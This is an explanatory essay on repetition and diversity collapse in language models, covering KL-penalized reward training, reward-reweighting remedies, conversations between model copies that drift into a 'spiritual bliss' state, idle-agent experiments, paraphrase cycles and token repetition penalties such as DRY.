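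When several outputs tie for the highest score, a model can maximize its average score without always giving the same one. If "hot" also scored 0.9, the toy model could always produce "good", always produce "hot", or mix the two in any proportion, and its average would still be 0.9. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, for math problems where every correct solution earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. A model that always gives the same correct solution and a model that spreads its answers evenly over all the correct solutions both get the highest possible score.

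Maximizing therefore always permits giving the same answer every time, but requires it only when one answer scores strictly higher than all the others. How often that happens depends on the scorer. An automatic check of math solutions constantly produces ties. A learned scorer that outputs decimals will almost never produce an exact tie. A lead of 0.001 is enough to make one answer the only optimum, even if no human reader could tell it from the second-best.

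Developers may not want a model to give the same answer every time, even when that answer is better than the alternatives. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a hypothetical model choosing between writing about a wedding and writing about a party. The wedding earns the higher reward, and repeated updates push its probability toward 1. The author objects that a reward should be feedback about what kinds of text are good, not an instruction to write about weddings every time.

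### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, training instead maximizes

average reward − β × the sum of π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model, usually the starting model, assigns to answer y. The sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

A short argument finds the best mixture. Suppose training shifts a tiny amount of probability toward answer y. Per unit of probability, this gains R(y) in reward and costs β × (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) in extra penalty. At the best mixture the net gain must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the total. So for some constant c,

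R(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = c.

Solving for π(y) gives the rule behind the earlier calculation about raters who prefer familiar text:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is a mixture because the logarithm grows with π(y), so each further point of probability for the same answer is worth a little less than the last. Returns now diminish.

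For the toy model, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.14 | Almost 0 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.004 | Almost 0 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.85 | Almost 1 |
| gone | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | Almost 0 |

With a strong penalty the model hardly changes, and with a weak one it produces "good" nearly every time. At a β of about 0.25, the higher reward of "good" offsets its lower starting probability, and the two leading words are equally likely.

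GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied this optimum by comparing answers in pairs. For two answers a and b, Z cancels out and the ratio of their probabilities is

π(a)/π(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

A small difference in reward can therefore become an enormous difference in probability. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other. At β = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000, and at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is roughly 10^43. The penalty still applies at that value, but the optimum is effectively a single answer.

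When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra 15 times as often as by geometry, and both solutions are correct, the ideal trained model does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse because weakening the penalty never makes the rarer solution more common relative to the other. But this problem is much milder than the one with unequal rewards, since the optimum is no narrower among the correct answers than the reference model. "Designed to mode collapse" describes the case of unequal rewards and a weak penalty better than it describes ties.

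### Possible but never seen

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seem to have proved the opposite. They trained one model to insert subtle errors into math solutions and another to catch them, and they wanted to ensure that the first model would not settle on a single kind of error. Their proof uses the same formula. An exponential is always greater than zero, so any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. They conclude that a KL penalty avoids mode collapse, another name for diversity collapse.

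The two results are compatible, because a probability of 10^−43 is greater than zero. A model that had given a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given that answer. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty shrinks. Their proof rules out a probability of exactly zero, but users care about which answers turn up in ten or a hundred tries.

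Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. The usual "reverse" version averages over the trained model's own answers, so it barely penalizes the model for dropping an answer. The "forward" version averages over answers from the target distribution, so it penalizes omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, both attribute the loss of variety to the reverse version, which reward training implicitly uses. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match its target exactly in either direction, so the shape of the target matters more.

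They also work out the optimum when developers penalize the forward divergence from the reference model, which is β × π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)). Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, at β = 0.01, this gives a ratio of about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Changing the direction of the divergence greatly weakens the preference for one answer in this example, but doesn't remove it. Real training stops short of the optimum, and direction may matter more there than the argument about perfect matching implies.

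### Choosing rewards to fit the outcome

GX-Chen and colleagues then ran the formula backward, looking for rewards whose optimum would be varied. Their method sets a threshold for what counts as a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, which they call the anchor. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

R(anchor) + β × log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y)).

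The method gives more extra reward to good answers that were rarer to begin with, just enough to make all the good answers equally probable at the optimum. In the toy model with a threshold of 0.6 and β = 0.1, "hot" is the anchor. The reward for "good" changes from 0.9 to 0.72, and each word ends up with a probability of about 0.49. Although "good" scored higher, the method is designed to treat the two words equally because both passed the threshold.

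In one test, a small Qwen model had to choose 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either choice as long as the format was right. With ordinary rewards, across a range of penalties, all but one run ended with the model always giving the same number. That number was usually 1, which the model had favored from the start. With the adjusted rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

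The ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum preserves the model's initial ratio between the two answers. It can't explain why a model that preferred 1 would stop choosing 2 entirely, unless the model hardly ever chose 2 to begin with, and it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Something about the training itself must have removed the other answer.

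The remedy helped less with harder tasks. The researchers trained another Qwen model to answer creative requests and counted how many of its ten answers to each request were really different. The average was 4.0 both before training and after a standard method, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the adjusted rewards, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. An independent scorer also rated the answers from the adjusted training higher. But by an embedding measure of meaning, every trained version gave less varied answers than the original model. In a drug-design task, the adjusted method found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method on the same computing budget, but its molecules fell into slightly fewer broad structural groups (59 compared with 67).

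### How a small lead grows

A model in reward training learns only from answers it gives. A common answer therefore gets credit more often than a rare one, even if both deserve the same credit. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that this feedback makes collapse inevitable.

Let p_i be the current probability of answer i, and let a_i be its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Sinha and colleagues consider a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, which it converts into probabilities the way a language model does for tokens. Following the exact slope of the average reward changes the number for answer i at the rate p_i × a_i. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

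p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j.

Suppose answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so its average reward is 0.6. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but A's lead over B grows because A's update is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while B's is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Following these equations exactly shows how far the lead grows:

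| Probability of the wrong answer | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 23 to 1 |

All mixtures of A and B are equally good, so the goal gives no reason to prefer A, but the model still drifts toward A while eliminating C. The same multiplier can even favor a worse answer for a while. For example, an answer worth 0.9 might have a probability of 0.8, an answer worth 1.0 a probability of 0.1, and an answer worth 0 the remaining 0.1. The updates are then 0.064 for the common answer and 0.018 for the better one.

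Calling collapse "inevitable" is too strong, though. Sinha and colleagues write that equal rewards don't prevent collapse, but this is true only while the model might still give some worse answer. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the exact update, so a model choosing only between A and B at odds of 2 to 1 would stay at those odds.

They also write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains the average reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective. It adds a term to the update that pulls the model back toward the reference as it moves away, and the new optimum keeps A and B at exactly the ratio they had in the reference. The feedback argument therefore applies to training with no penalty, or with one too weak to matter over a training run.

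Random sampling has effects that the exact equations leave out. Lochab and colleagues trained a very simple model with three correct answers that all began equally probable. Whichever answer happened to come up more often gained probability, which made it come up even more often, until it took over. Chance therefore determined which answer won. An answer that becomes rare enough is very unlikely to recover. With 16 samples per update, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in a given update, and it earns no credit when it doesn't appear. This could explain why some of the runs with a choice between 1 and 2 ended up on 2.

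Lochab and colleagues tried to correct the drift by adding a penalty for uneven probabilities among the correct answers. They tested it on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. The share of math problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 75 to 78 percent, from 80 to 83 percent and from 68 to 73 percent. Accuracy on a single attempt fell by two percentage points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. Spreading probability over several correct solutions did little harm to single-attempt accuracy here, which makes sense if the earlier concentration had brought no extra reward.

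### Dividing the reward by popularity

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sample. Suppose 12 of 16 sampled answers are A and 4 are B, each with a reward of 1. Each A then earns 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B earns 1/0.25, or 4. Both groups earn 16 in total, so B is no longer at a disadvantage for being rare.

They prove that, in the simplified model, training now settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, so answers worth 1.0 and 0.9 end up at 53 and 47 percent. This prevents collapse but no longer maximizes the average reward. In the toy model of soup, "good" would have a probability of only 0.45, while "gone", the worst word, would have 0.10. The average reward would be 0.65, compared with 0.9 for always producing "good".

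This matters less if wrong answers earn nothing. The main language-model experiment used a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, trained on puzzles with several valid solutions, and measured what share of all the valid solutions appeared in its samples.

| Type of puzzle | Standard training | Rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Which causes produce these effects | 16% | 44% |
| Which 3D structures fit this view from above | 32% | 90% |
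| Which logical formulas fit these observations | 10% | 61% |

An early lead can come from having more ways to reach one outcome than another. In another experiment, on a small grid, 35 routes led to one destination and seven to another, with the same reward at both. Under standard training, the program found both destinations early on but ended up going almost always to the one with more routes. With the adjusted rewards, it kept visiting both, although it still used only a few of the routes to each.

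The method works only if a program can count how often each outcome occurs. If a model writes 16 essays and no two are word for word the same, each has a frequency of one in 16, and dividing the rewards by it does not change their relative sizes. Someone would first have to decide which essays count as the same, and that is the problem of levels again.

### When answers count together

In the standard setup, a scorer rates one answer at a time, so the thousandth copy of an answer gets the same score as the first. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, consider scoring a group of answers by the best one in it. This alone doesn't reward variety, because if it is certain which answer is best, a model that always gives that answer will have it in every group.

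Variety pays when the scorer's standard is uncertain as well. Suppose 70 percent of the people who ask for a poem want a funny one, 30 percent want a sad one, and the model can't tell who wants which. If each person gets one poem, always writing funny poems pleases 70 percent of them, and nothing else does better. Now suppose each person gets two poems, written independently, and is happy if either one fits. Always writing funny poems still pleases 70 percent. Writing each poem as a funny one with probability 0.7 pleases

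0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79,

or 79 percent, which is the most that any mixture can achieve. A second funny poem is worthless to someone who wanted a sad one.

One proof shows that when several tastes are equally common and each is satisfied by a different answer, the only optimum is to give all those answers equally often. This holds for any group size of two or more. The system maximizes just as hard as before, but doing so now requires variety because repeated answers no longer add to the total.

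### Dividing resources

Yudkowsky's optimizer divides matter and energy among different uses, while a chatbot divides probability among answers, but nearly the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose an agent has 100 units of ingredients and can make lemon cheesecake, worth 1.00 per unit, or vanilla cheesecake, worth 0.99 per unit.

If the agent simply adds up the value of everything it makes, it should make only lemon. Each unit moved from vanilla to lemon gains 0.01, however much lemon there is already. Suppose instead that the value of each flavor grows with the square root of its amount, so that 100 units of lemon are worth ten times as much as one unit. With x units of lemon, the total value is

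1.00 × √x + 0.99 × √(100 − x).

At the best split, the next bit of either flavor must add the same value, which requires

1.00/√x = 0.99/√(100 − x).

Squaring and rearranging gives x = 100/(1 + 0.99²), or about 50.5.

| Allocation | Value if amounts simply add up | Value with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| All lemon | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 50.5 lemon, 49.5 vanilla | 99.5 | 14.1 |
| All vanilla | 99.0 | 9.9 |

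Both agents maximize their own measure of value, yet a one percent difference in value leads one to make only lemon and the other to favor lemon by a single unit. Being a maximizer therefore doesn't determine which of these outcomes an agent produces. The KL penalty worked for the same reason as the square root, because both reduce the value of giving more to an option that already has a lot. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning (2025)* lists other objectives of this type, including one that rewards an agent less for being in a situation the more often it has been there.

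Diminishing returns produce variety only if they apply to each kind separately. Suppose the agent values the square root of its total cheesecake, with lemon counting 1.00 per unit and vanilla 0.99. Each extra unit is worth less than the last, but a unit of lemon always adds more value than a unit of vanilla, so the agent makes only lemon. A paperclip maximizer that cared less about each additional paperclip would likewise have no reason to make a second type of paperclip.

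Linearity in probabilities is also easy to confuse with linearity in copies. Every expected-utility maximizer is linear in probabilities by definition, so it never needs to choose at random and can settle on one best plan. That plan may still contain a lot of variety. If somebody asks for a book of 100 poems and judges it as a whole, the best book probably contains 100 different poems, and a maximizer could produce that same book every time. Settling on one option leads to repetition only if the option is something small, such as a single poem or a type of cheesecake, and the agent chooses it repeatedly.

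### The conditions for repetition

A maximizer has reason to fill its world with copies of one thing under three conditions. The first is that value adds up across copies. This fails for a proof or a piece of news, because nobody learns anything new from a second copy. The second is that returns do not diminish, so the millionth copy is worth as much as the first. The square-root agent does not meet this condition, because each additional unit of lemon adds some value for it, but less than the one before.

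The remaining condition is that making another copy takes few resources compared with making something else. If lemons run short, even an agent that simply adds up value will switch to vanilla once the next lemon cheesecake takes over about one percent more resources to make than a vanilla one. An agent with diminishing returns can also repeat itself if new ideas take too much to develop. The square-root agent gains about 4.1 in value by making both flavors, so it would do better to make only lemon if developing a vanilla recipe used up more value than that.

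A paperclip maximizer meets the first two conditions because its goal is a count, and it meets the third as long as raw materials are easy to get. Much reward training also meets all three. The scorer judges each answer separately, and the thousandth wedding party gets as much reward as the first and is no harder to generate. This similarity between the over-trained story model and Yudkowsky's optimizer supports the third premise for goals that count copies, but not for maximizers in general.

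Repetition loops don't fit the pattern as well. The hundredth paperclip adds as much to a paperclip maximizer's total as the first, but greedy decoding has no total that grows with each copy of a sentence. It maximizes only the probability of the next token, and another copy can't raise the probability of the text.

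## Repetition in models left to run without a task

Some researchers have connected two copies of a language model and let them talk about anything. Others have left a single model running for hours without a task. Some of these runs settle into one activity and continue it until the program stops. Of all the repetition in language models, this kind looks most like the behavior of an agent that never gets bored of its favorite activity.

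### Conversations between copies of Claude

In 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's behavior, for Claude Opus 4. The company's researchers had connected two copies of the model, given them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. The copies then thanked each other more and more profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or empty messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it emerged without intentional training.

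The state also appeared in some safety tests where an automated auditor gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. One began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with short lines about emptiness and a gateless gate. The over-trained model similarly turned every story into a wedding party, however the story began.

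When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the emoji and the silence. The long silences therefore came partly from a program that kept requesting another message after the conversation was effectively over. The early endings are also evidence that the model wasn't trying to reach the blissful state, because a maximizer would not stop short of its goal just because it had the option.

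### Where debates end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for similar patterns in conversations that had a subject. They had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of 20 topics, such as zoos and school uniforms. Most debates lasted 20 turns. They converted the messages to numbers with an embedding model and subtracted the average for each topic to reduce the effect of the subject. They then compared the final messages of eight models.

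The debates began close together, but each model's debates drifted toward their own region. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance from a model's end points to those of its nearest neighbor and divided it by the spread of the model's own end points. They interpreted a score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

This threshold is too easy to pass. If spread means the average squared distance from the center, the score always equals

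1 + (neighbor's spread + squared distance between the two centers) / own spread.

It can't fall below 1, and two models with identical end regions would score 2.

Another of Ko and Geiping's tests gives better evidence that the end of a debate depends more on which model is talking than on the subject. They grouped the debates' end points by model and then by topic, and computed a silhouette score for each grouping. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. It was 0.066 for models and −0.032 for topics. Randomly shuffled labels almost never scored as high as the model labels, although the models' regions overlap a great deal. The pattern held when the copies had neutral roles and when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates.

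The region where a model's debates end up is also broad. In five of the eight models, the final messages on different topics varied more than the first messages. The debates became alike mostly in manner. Across all the debates, including those between different models, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the speakers had started on opposite sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 also commented frequently on the conversation itself.

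When two different models debated, each usually ended partway toward the region where its partner ended when debating a copy of itself. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 percent of the way and Claude Haiku 27 percent. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did when talking to their own copies.

### Which newer models reach the blissful state

Models other than Claude also drift into spiritual language. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between two copies of each of seven models. They told both copies they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore, and opened each conversation with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each stretch of conversation into one of six phases. The researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and near-wordless symbols, as the blissful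 state.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. So the state occurs in models from at least four companies, but not in every model from the company that first reported it. The study included two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only in surveys and safety tests.

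Other models develop different habits. Copies of GPT-5.2 tend to design procedures and keep refining them. In one conversation that began with rock climbing, they discussed how gyms grade their routes and ended up repeating the line "Grades are local" to each other. A prompt that forbade frameworks, protocols and code helped only for a while, and by turn 22 the copies were building a decision procedure again.

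### Ten hours with nothing to do

In an informal 2025 test described in *Does AI Get Bored?*, Tim Kellogg told models that they had "10 hours" to use however they wanted. The program measured time by the amount of text a model produced. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, for example, a model that had written 30,000 would get a message that seven hours remained. These countdown messages were the only replies it got. In some runs, the models could also draw pictures, search the web or skip forward and backward in the pretend time.

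Many models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long series of nearly identical messages. DeepSeek V3 kept asking what the countdown was for and offering to set a reminder. In one run, Kimi K2 drew clock face after clock face, though elsewhere it wrote a poem about the passing hours. Some models broke out of collapse and started something new.

| Model | Collapsed | Broke out |
|---|---|---|
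| GPT-5 | Not in every conversation | Frequently |
| DeepSeek R1 | To some extent | Regularly |
| gpt-oss, both sizes | Yes | Frequently |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | Fairly well |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | Not reliably |
| Qwen3 80B, both versions | Always | None reported |

GPT-5 was the only model that got through entire conversations without collapsing. In one, it planned a routine and followed it, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part story and doing memory exercises.

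Kellogg suspects that training models to use tools and pursue goals over many steps helps them break out of repetition. DeepSeek V3 got stuck, while R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning, regularly escaped. Much of that further training was reward training, so if the comparison is representative, models with more reward training repeat themselves less.

But the evidence is weak. Kellogg does not report how many runs each model had. If each model had three runs and a 50% chance of collapsing in each, it would have a one-in-eight chance of collapsing in all three. One or two of the 14 models in Kellogg's summary would then probably look as if they always collapsed. The setup also encourages repetition, because a model trained to answer messages received almost the same message dozens of times and could be expected to give similar replies.

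A more systematic test found much less repetition. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each for ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note to read at the start of the next. It could also store memories and message a human operator. The program issued a warning when a model's notes became too similar, but this rarely happened.

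GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each gave themselves projects in all three of their runs. In one run, o3 started with ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning trails, wrote code for it and then checked the code for mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature in all three of its runs. In one, it went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems, chaos theory and game theory.

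Three runs per model is very few, but chance alone probably doesn't explain this consistency. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, which occurred seven, four and seven times. If runs fell into these patterns at random with those frequencies, three or more of the six models would each show a single pattern in all three runs only about 3 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 collapsed in Kellogg's test but not in Szeider's, so the setup evidently matters a lot. Szeider's instructions described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. This comes close to asking for novelty, so the test can't show that models seek it unprompted. Opus also kept changing subjects while continuing the same activity, so whether it repeated itself depends on how broadly its behavior is described.

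### Settling without aiming

A process that takes its own output as its next input can settle into a cycle without maximizing anything. Suppose two models converse, and their messages vary along a single scale from reserved to effusive. The first model's typical message is at 0 and the second's is at 10. In each reply, the first model starts from the second's last message and moves 30 percent of the way toward its own typical message. The second does the same but moves only 10 percent of the way.

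Wherever this conversation starts, it ends up alternating between about 1.9 and 2.7. Both numbers are much closer to the first model's typical message, because that model moves the conversation more strongly toward its typical message, as Claude Haiku did in the debates. If the two models were identical, their messages would converge on their shared typical message. Neither model compares possible conversations or prefers one ending to another. Describing the system as minimizing its distance from the final cycle would only restate that it settles into that cycle.

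Real models do something similar when they paraphrase their own text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. A sentence can have an enormous number of paraphrases, but the models tended to alternate between two groups of very similar versions. One sentence about the US Senate filibuster began "In this way" in round seven, "In this manner" in round eight and "In this way" again in round nine.

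The measure of the cycle is how similar each version is to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning that the two are always identical. The English scores included 0.60 for the larger Llama 3 model and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. For comparison, a single direct paraphrase has a similarity of only about 0.32 to the original.

The cycle persisted when researchers switched prompts at random, alternated among four models or raised the temperature, until the text became nonsense. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round barely weakened it. Translating a text back and forth produced the same pattern.

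The task helps explain why the cycle has two steps. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. Given B, the model has to change the wording, but it can return A because its input doesn't include earlier rounds. When Wang and colleagues added the previous version to the input and required a paraphrase different from both texts, the model settled into a cycle of three.

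This example still involves some maximizing, though, because the program generated ten candidates in each round and passed the most probable one to the next. Suppose the fit s(A, B) between two sentences is the same in both directions, and the program always picks the sentence that best fits the current one. If it goes from A to B and then to C, s(B, C) must be at least as high as s(A, B), because A was also available at the second step. The fit can therefore never fall, and with finitely many sentences it must eventually stop rising. From then on, unless there are ties, the program alternates between the same two sentences forever.

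Real paraphrasing is only roughly symmetrical, but the results follow this pattern. Over successive rounds, each version became easier to predict from either the version before it or the one after it. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle. So a series of small maximizing steps can lead toward an outcome that nobody set as a goal.

But the program looks only one step ahead, so it stops at the first pair of sentences it can't improve in a single step, even if a much better pair exists elsewhere. A paperclip maximizer compares whole plans and would abandon its current method for a better one. Researchers can't tell from repetition alone which kind of process produced it, but they could learn more by offering the system a better option, or a way to stop, and seeing what it does.

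### What earlier training contributes

Training maximized a score, even if nothing does so during a conversation. In the example with two models, the cycle depends on each model's typical message, which reward training may have determined. The blissful state could then be a result of optimization, even though the model isn't optimizing for it during the conversation.

Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discussed this possibility in *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 magazine interview. Bowman suggested that training after the base stage teaches models to take conversations in a warmer, more curious and open-hearted direction, and that two copies talking to each other amplify this tendency over 50 turns. If each message were 5 percent warmer than the last, the conversation would be more than 11 times as warm after 50 turns as it was at the start.

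Long conversations go from excitement to calm and then to near silence, whereas simple amplification would make them keep getting more intense. Fish found these shifts interesting for that reason, and was surprised that this tendency prevailed over all the others. Bowman also pointed out that versions of Claude differ in too many ways for comparing them to reveal the cause.

Base models would be a better comparison because they have had no reward training. But Anthropic, Ko and Geiping, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues all studied conversations between fully trained chatbots. The open models in the paraphrasing experiment had also been trained to follow instructions.

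The nearest evidence comes from a survey in which Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked a base version of Llama 3.1 and its finished counterpart whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. The base model's answers were mostly within the normal human range. The finished model, trained further by imitation and reward, rated the world as significantly less good, safe and alive. Later training made this model's description of the world bleaker, whereas conversations between copies of other models raised their scores on the same questions. This makes it harder to explain the blissful state as a cheerful outlook that training instilled, though results from one pair of models can't rule that out.

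Copies of Olmo from successive training stages allow a closer look at the loops themselves. In 2026 tests with five conversations per copy, pairs of Olmo models behaved very differently depending on the stage:

| Stage of training | Typical conversation between two copies |
|---|---|
| Late in imitation | The same polite offers of help, repeated word for word |
| After preference training | Varied subjects, including programming lessons and a fantasy story that kept moving forward |
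| Early in reinforcement learning | Detailed discussions of physics and biology |
| Late in reinforcement learning | Short, calm messages about being present, in four of five conversations |

The exact loops appeared before Olmo's own reward training, which therefore can't have caused them. Preference training made the conversations more varied, and only prolonged reinforcement learning produced something like the blissful state. The finished model was less uniform. When the test ended, at least one of its conversations was still making progress on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life.

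## What it takes to value variety

The fourth premise of the argument from analogy is that a maximizer will repeat itself unless it explicitly values variety. Programmers have been adding explicit terms for variety to language models and game-playing agents for years, and these terms usually reduce the kind of repetition they measure. But a model penalized for copying phrases can still tell the same story in new words, and an agent rewarded for surprise can end up watching static on a television.

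### Penalties on repeated tokens

The simplest terms act on single tokens while a model writes. Each token has a score called a logit, which the program converts into a probability. Subtracting d from a token's logit divides its odds relative to the other tokens by e^d. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each time the token has appeared.

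Suppose a loop has pushed the next token's probability to 99.9 percent, or odds of 999 to 1, and none of the alternatives has appeared yet. A presence penalty of 1 divides the odds by 2.7, which lowers the probability to 99.7 percent, and further repeats don't increase the penalty. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the probability to 87 percent after ten appearances and 4 percent after 20. The frequency penalty works like the diminishing returns that led an agent to make two flavors of cheesecake.

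Both penalties also fall on commas, line breaks and the name of the main character. A method called DRY, for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only when it would extend a repetition of earlier text. In "Yesterday the cat sat on the mat. Today the cat sat on the", the last five words have appeared before, followed by "mat", so DRY penalizes "mat". If the second sentence began "She wiped the" instead, only one word would match, and DRY would not penalize "mat".

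With the usual settings, the penalty for a match of n tokens is 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2), starting at two tokens. If each word is one token, the penalty for "mat" is about 4.3, which divides its odds by 73. For a match of ten tokens, the penalty is about 70, which in practice rules out the next token.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues published a controlled trial of DRY, *Don't Repeat Yourself*, in August 2026. They collected 16,566 texts from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often a new token extended a sequence of four or more tokens already in the text. They also gave school math problems to a model with 70 billion parameters.

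| Method | Tokens that extended an earlier sequence | Math problems solved (70B model) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Random penalties, as frequent as DRY's | 12.1% | – |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | – |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | – |
| Repetition penalty, which rescales the logits of earlier tokens | 8.3% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |
| Ban on repeating any four tokens | 4.3% | 81.2% |

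DRY cut these repeats by 47 percent. This measure somewhat overstates the improvement, because it counts almost exactly what DRY penalizes. But when people were shown pairs of texts from the 7-billion-parameter model, they also preferred DRY's text for avoiding loops 48 percent of the time and the unpenalized text 7 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. Weidmann and colleagues state that DRY acts only on exact copies. It does not penalize a model for making the same point in different words.

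### The loops that DRY misses

Some repetition belongs in a text, such as the marks in every row of a table or the speakers' names in a play. DRY therefore stops matching at "breakers", which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. When Weidmann and colleagues removed this exception, the share of steps at which DRY penalized tokens required by the format rose from 1.2 to 28 percent.

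*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, October 2026) showed that the exception also creates a blind spot. If nucleus sampling has a threshold of 90 percent and one token has a probability of 95 percent, it can draw only that token. Once this is true of every token in a repeated passage, the chance of leaving the loop is exactly zero, and Chen and Wang call the loop locked. They gave 11 models passages repeated up to 200 times in a row. By the last ten copies, nucleus sampling had locked 71 to 100 percent of the passages, while sampling from the full distribution had locked none.

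A penalty can stop a loop only if it grows large enough. In a list of short quoted lines, a breaker appears every few tokens and resets DRY's count of repeated tokens. If the longest stretch between breakers is six tokens, the penalty never exceeds 4.3, even after a thousand copies. DRY therefore acts on this loop much like a presence penalty, which doesn't grow with more copies either.

To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at regular intervals. With a colon after every six tokens, 61 percent of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 percent with a colon after every eight. Semicolons, which are not breakers, had no such effect. When six models wrote freely with DRY switched on, 199 loops persisted, and none had more than seven tokens between breakers.

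One way to reduce looping is to penalize a continuation that has already followed the same 24 tokens, and to triple the penalty with each recurrence. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this reduced the number of loops from 167 to 34, and the number of loops that ran until the program cut them off from 150 to zero.

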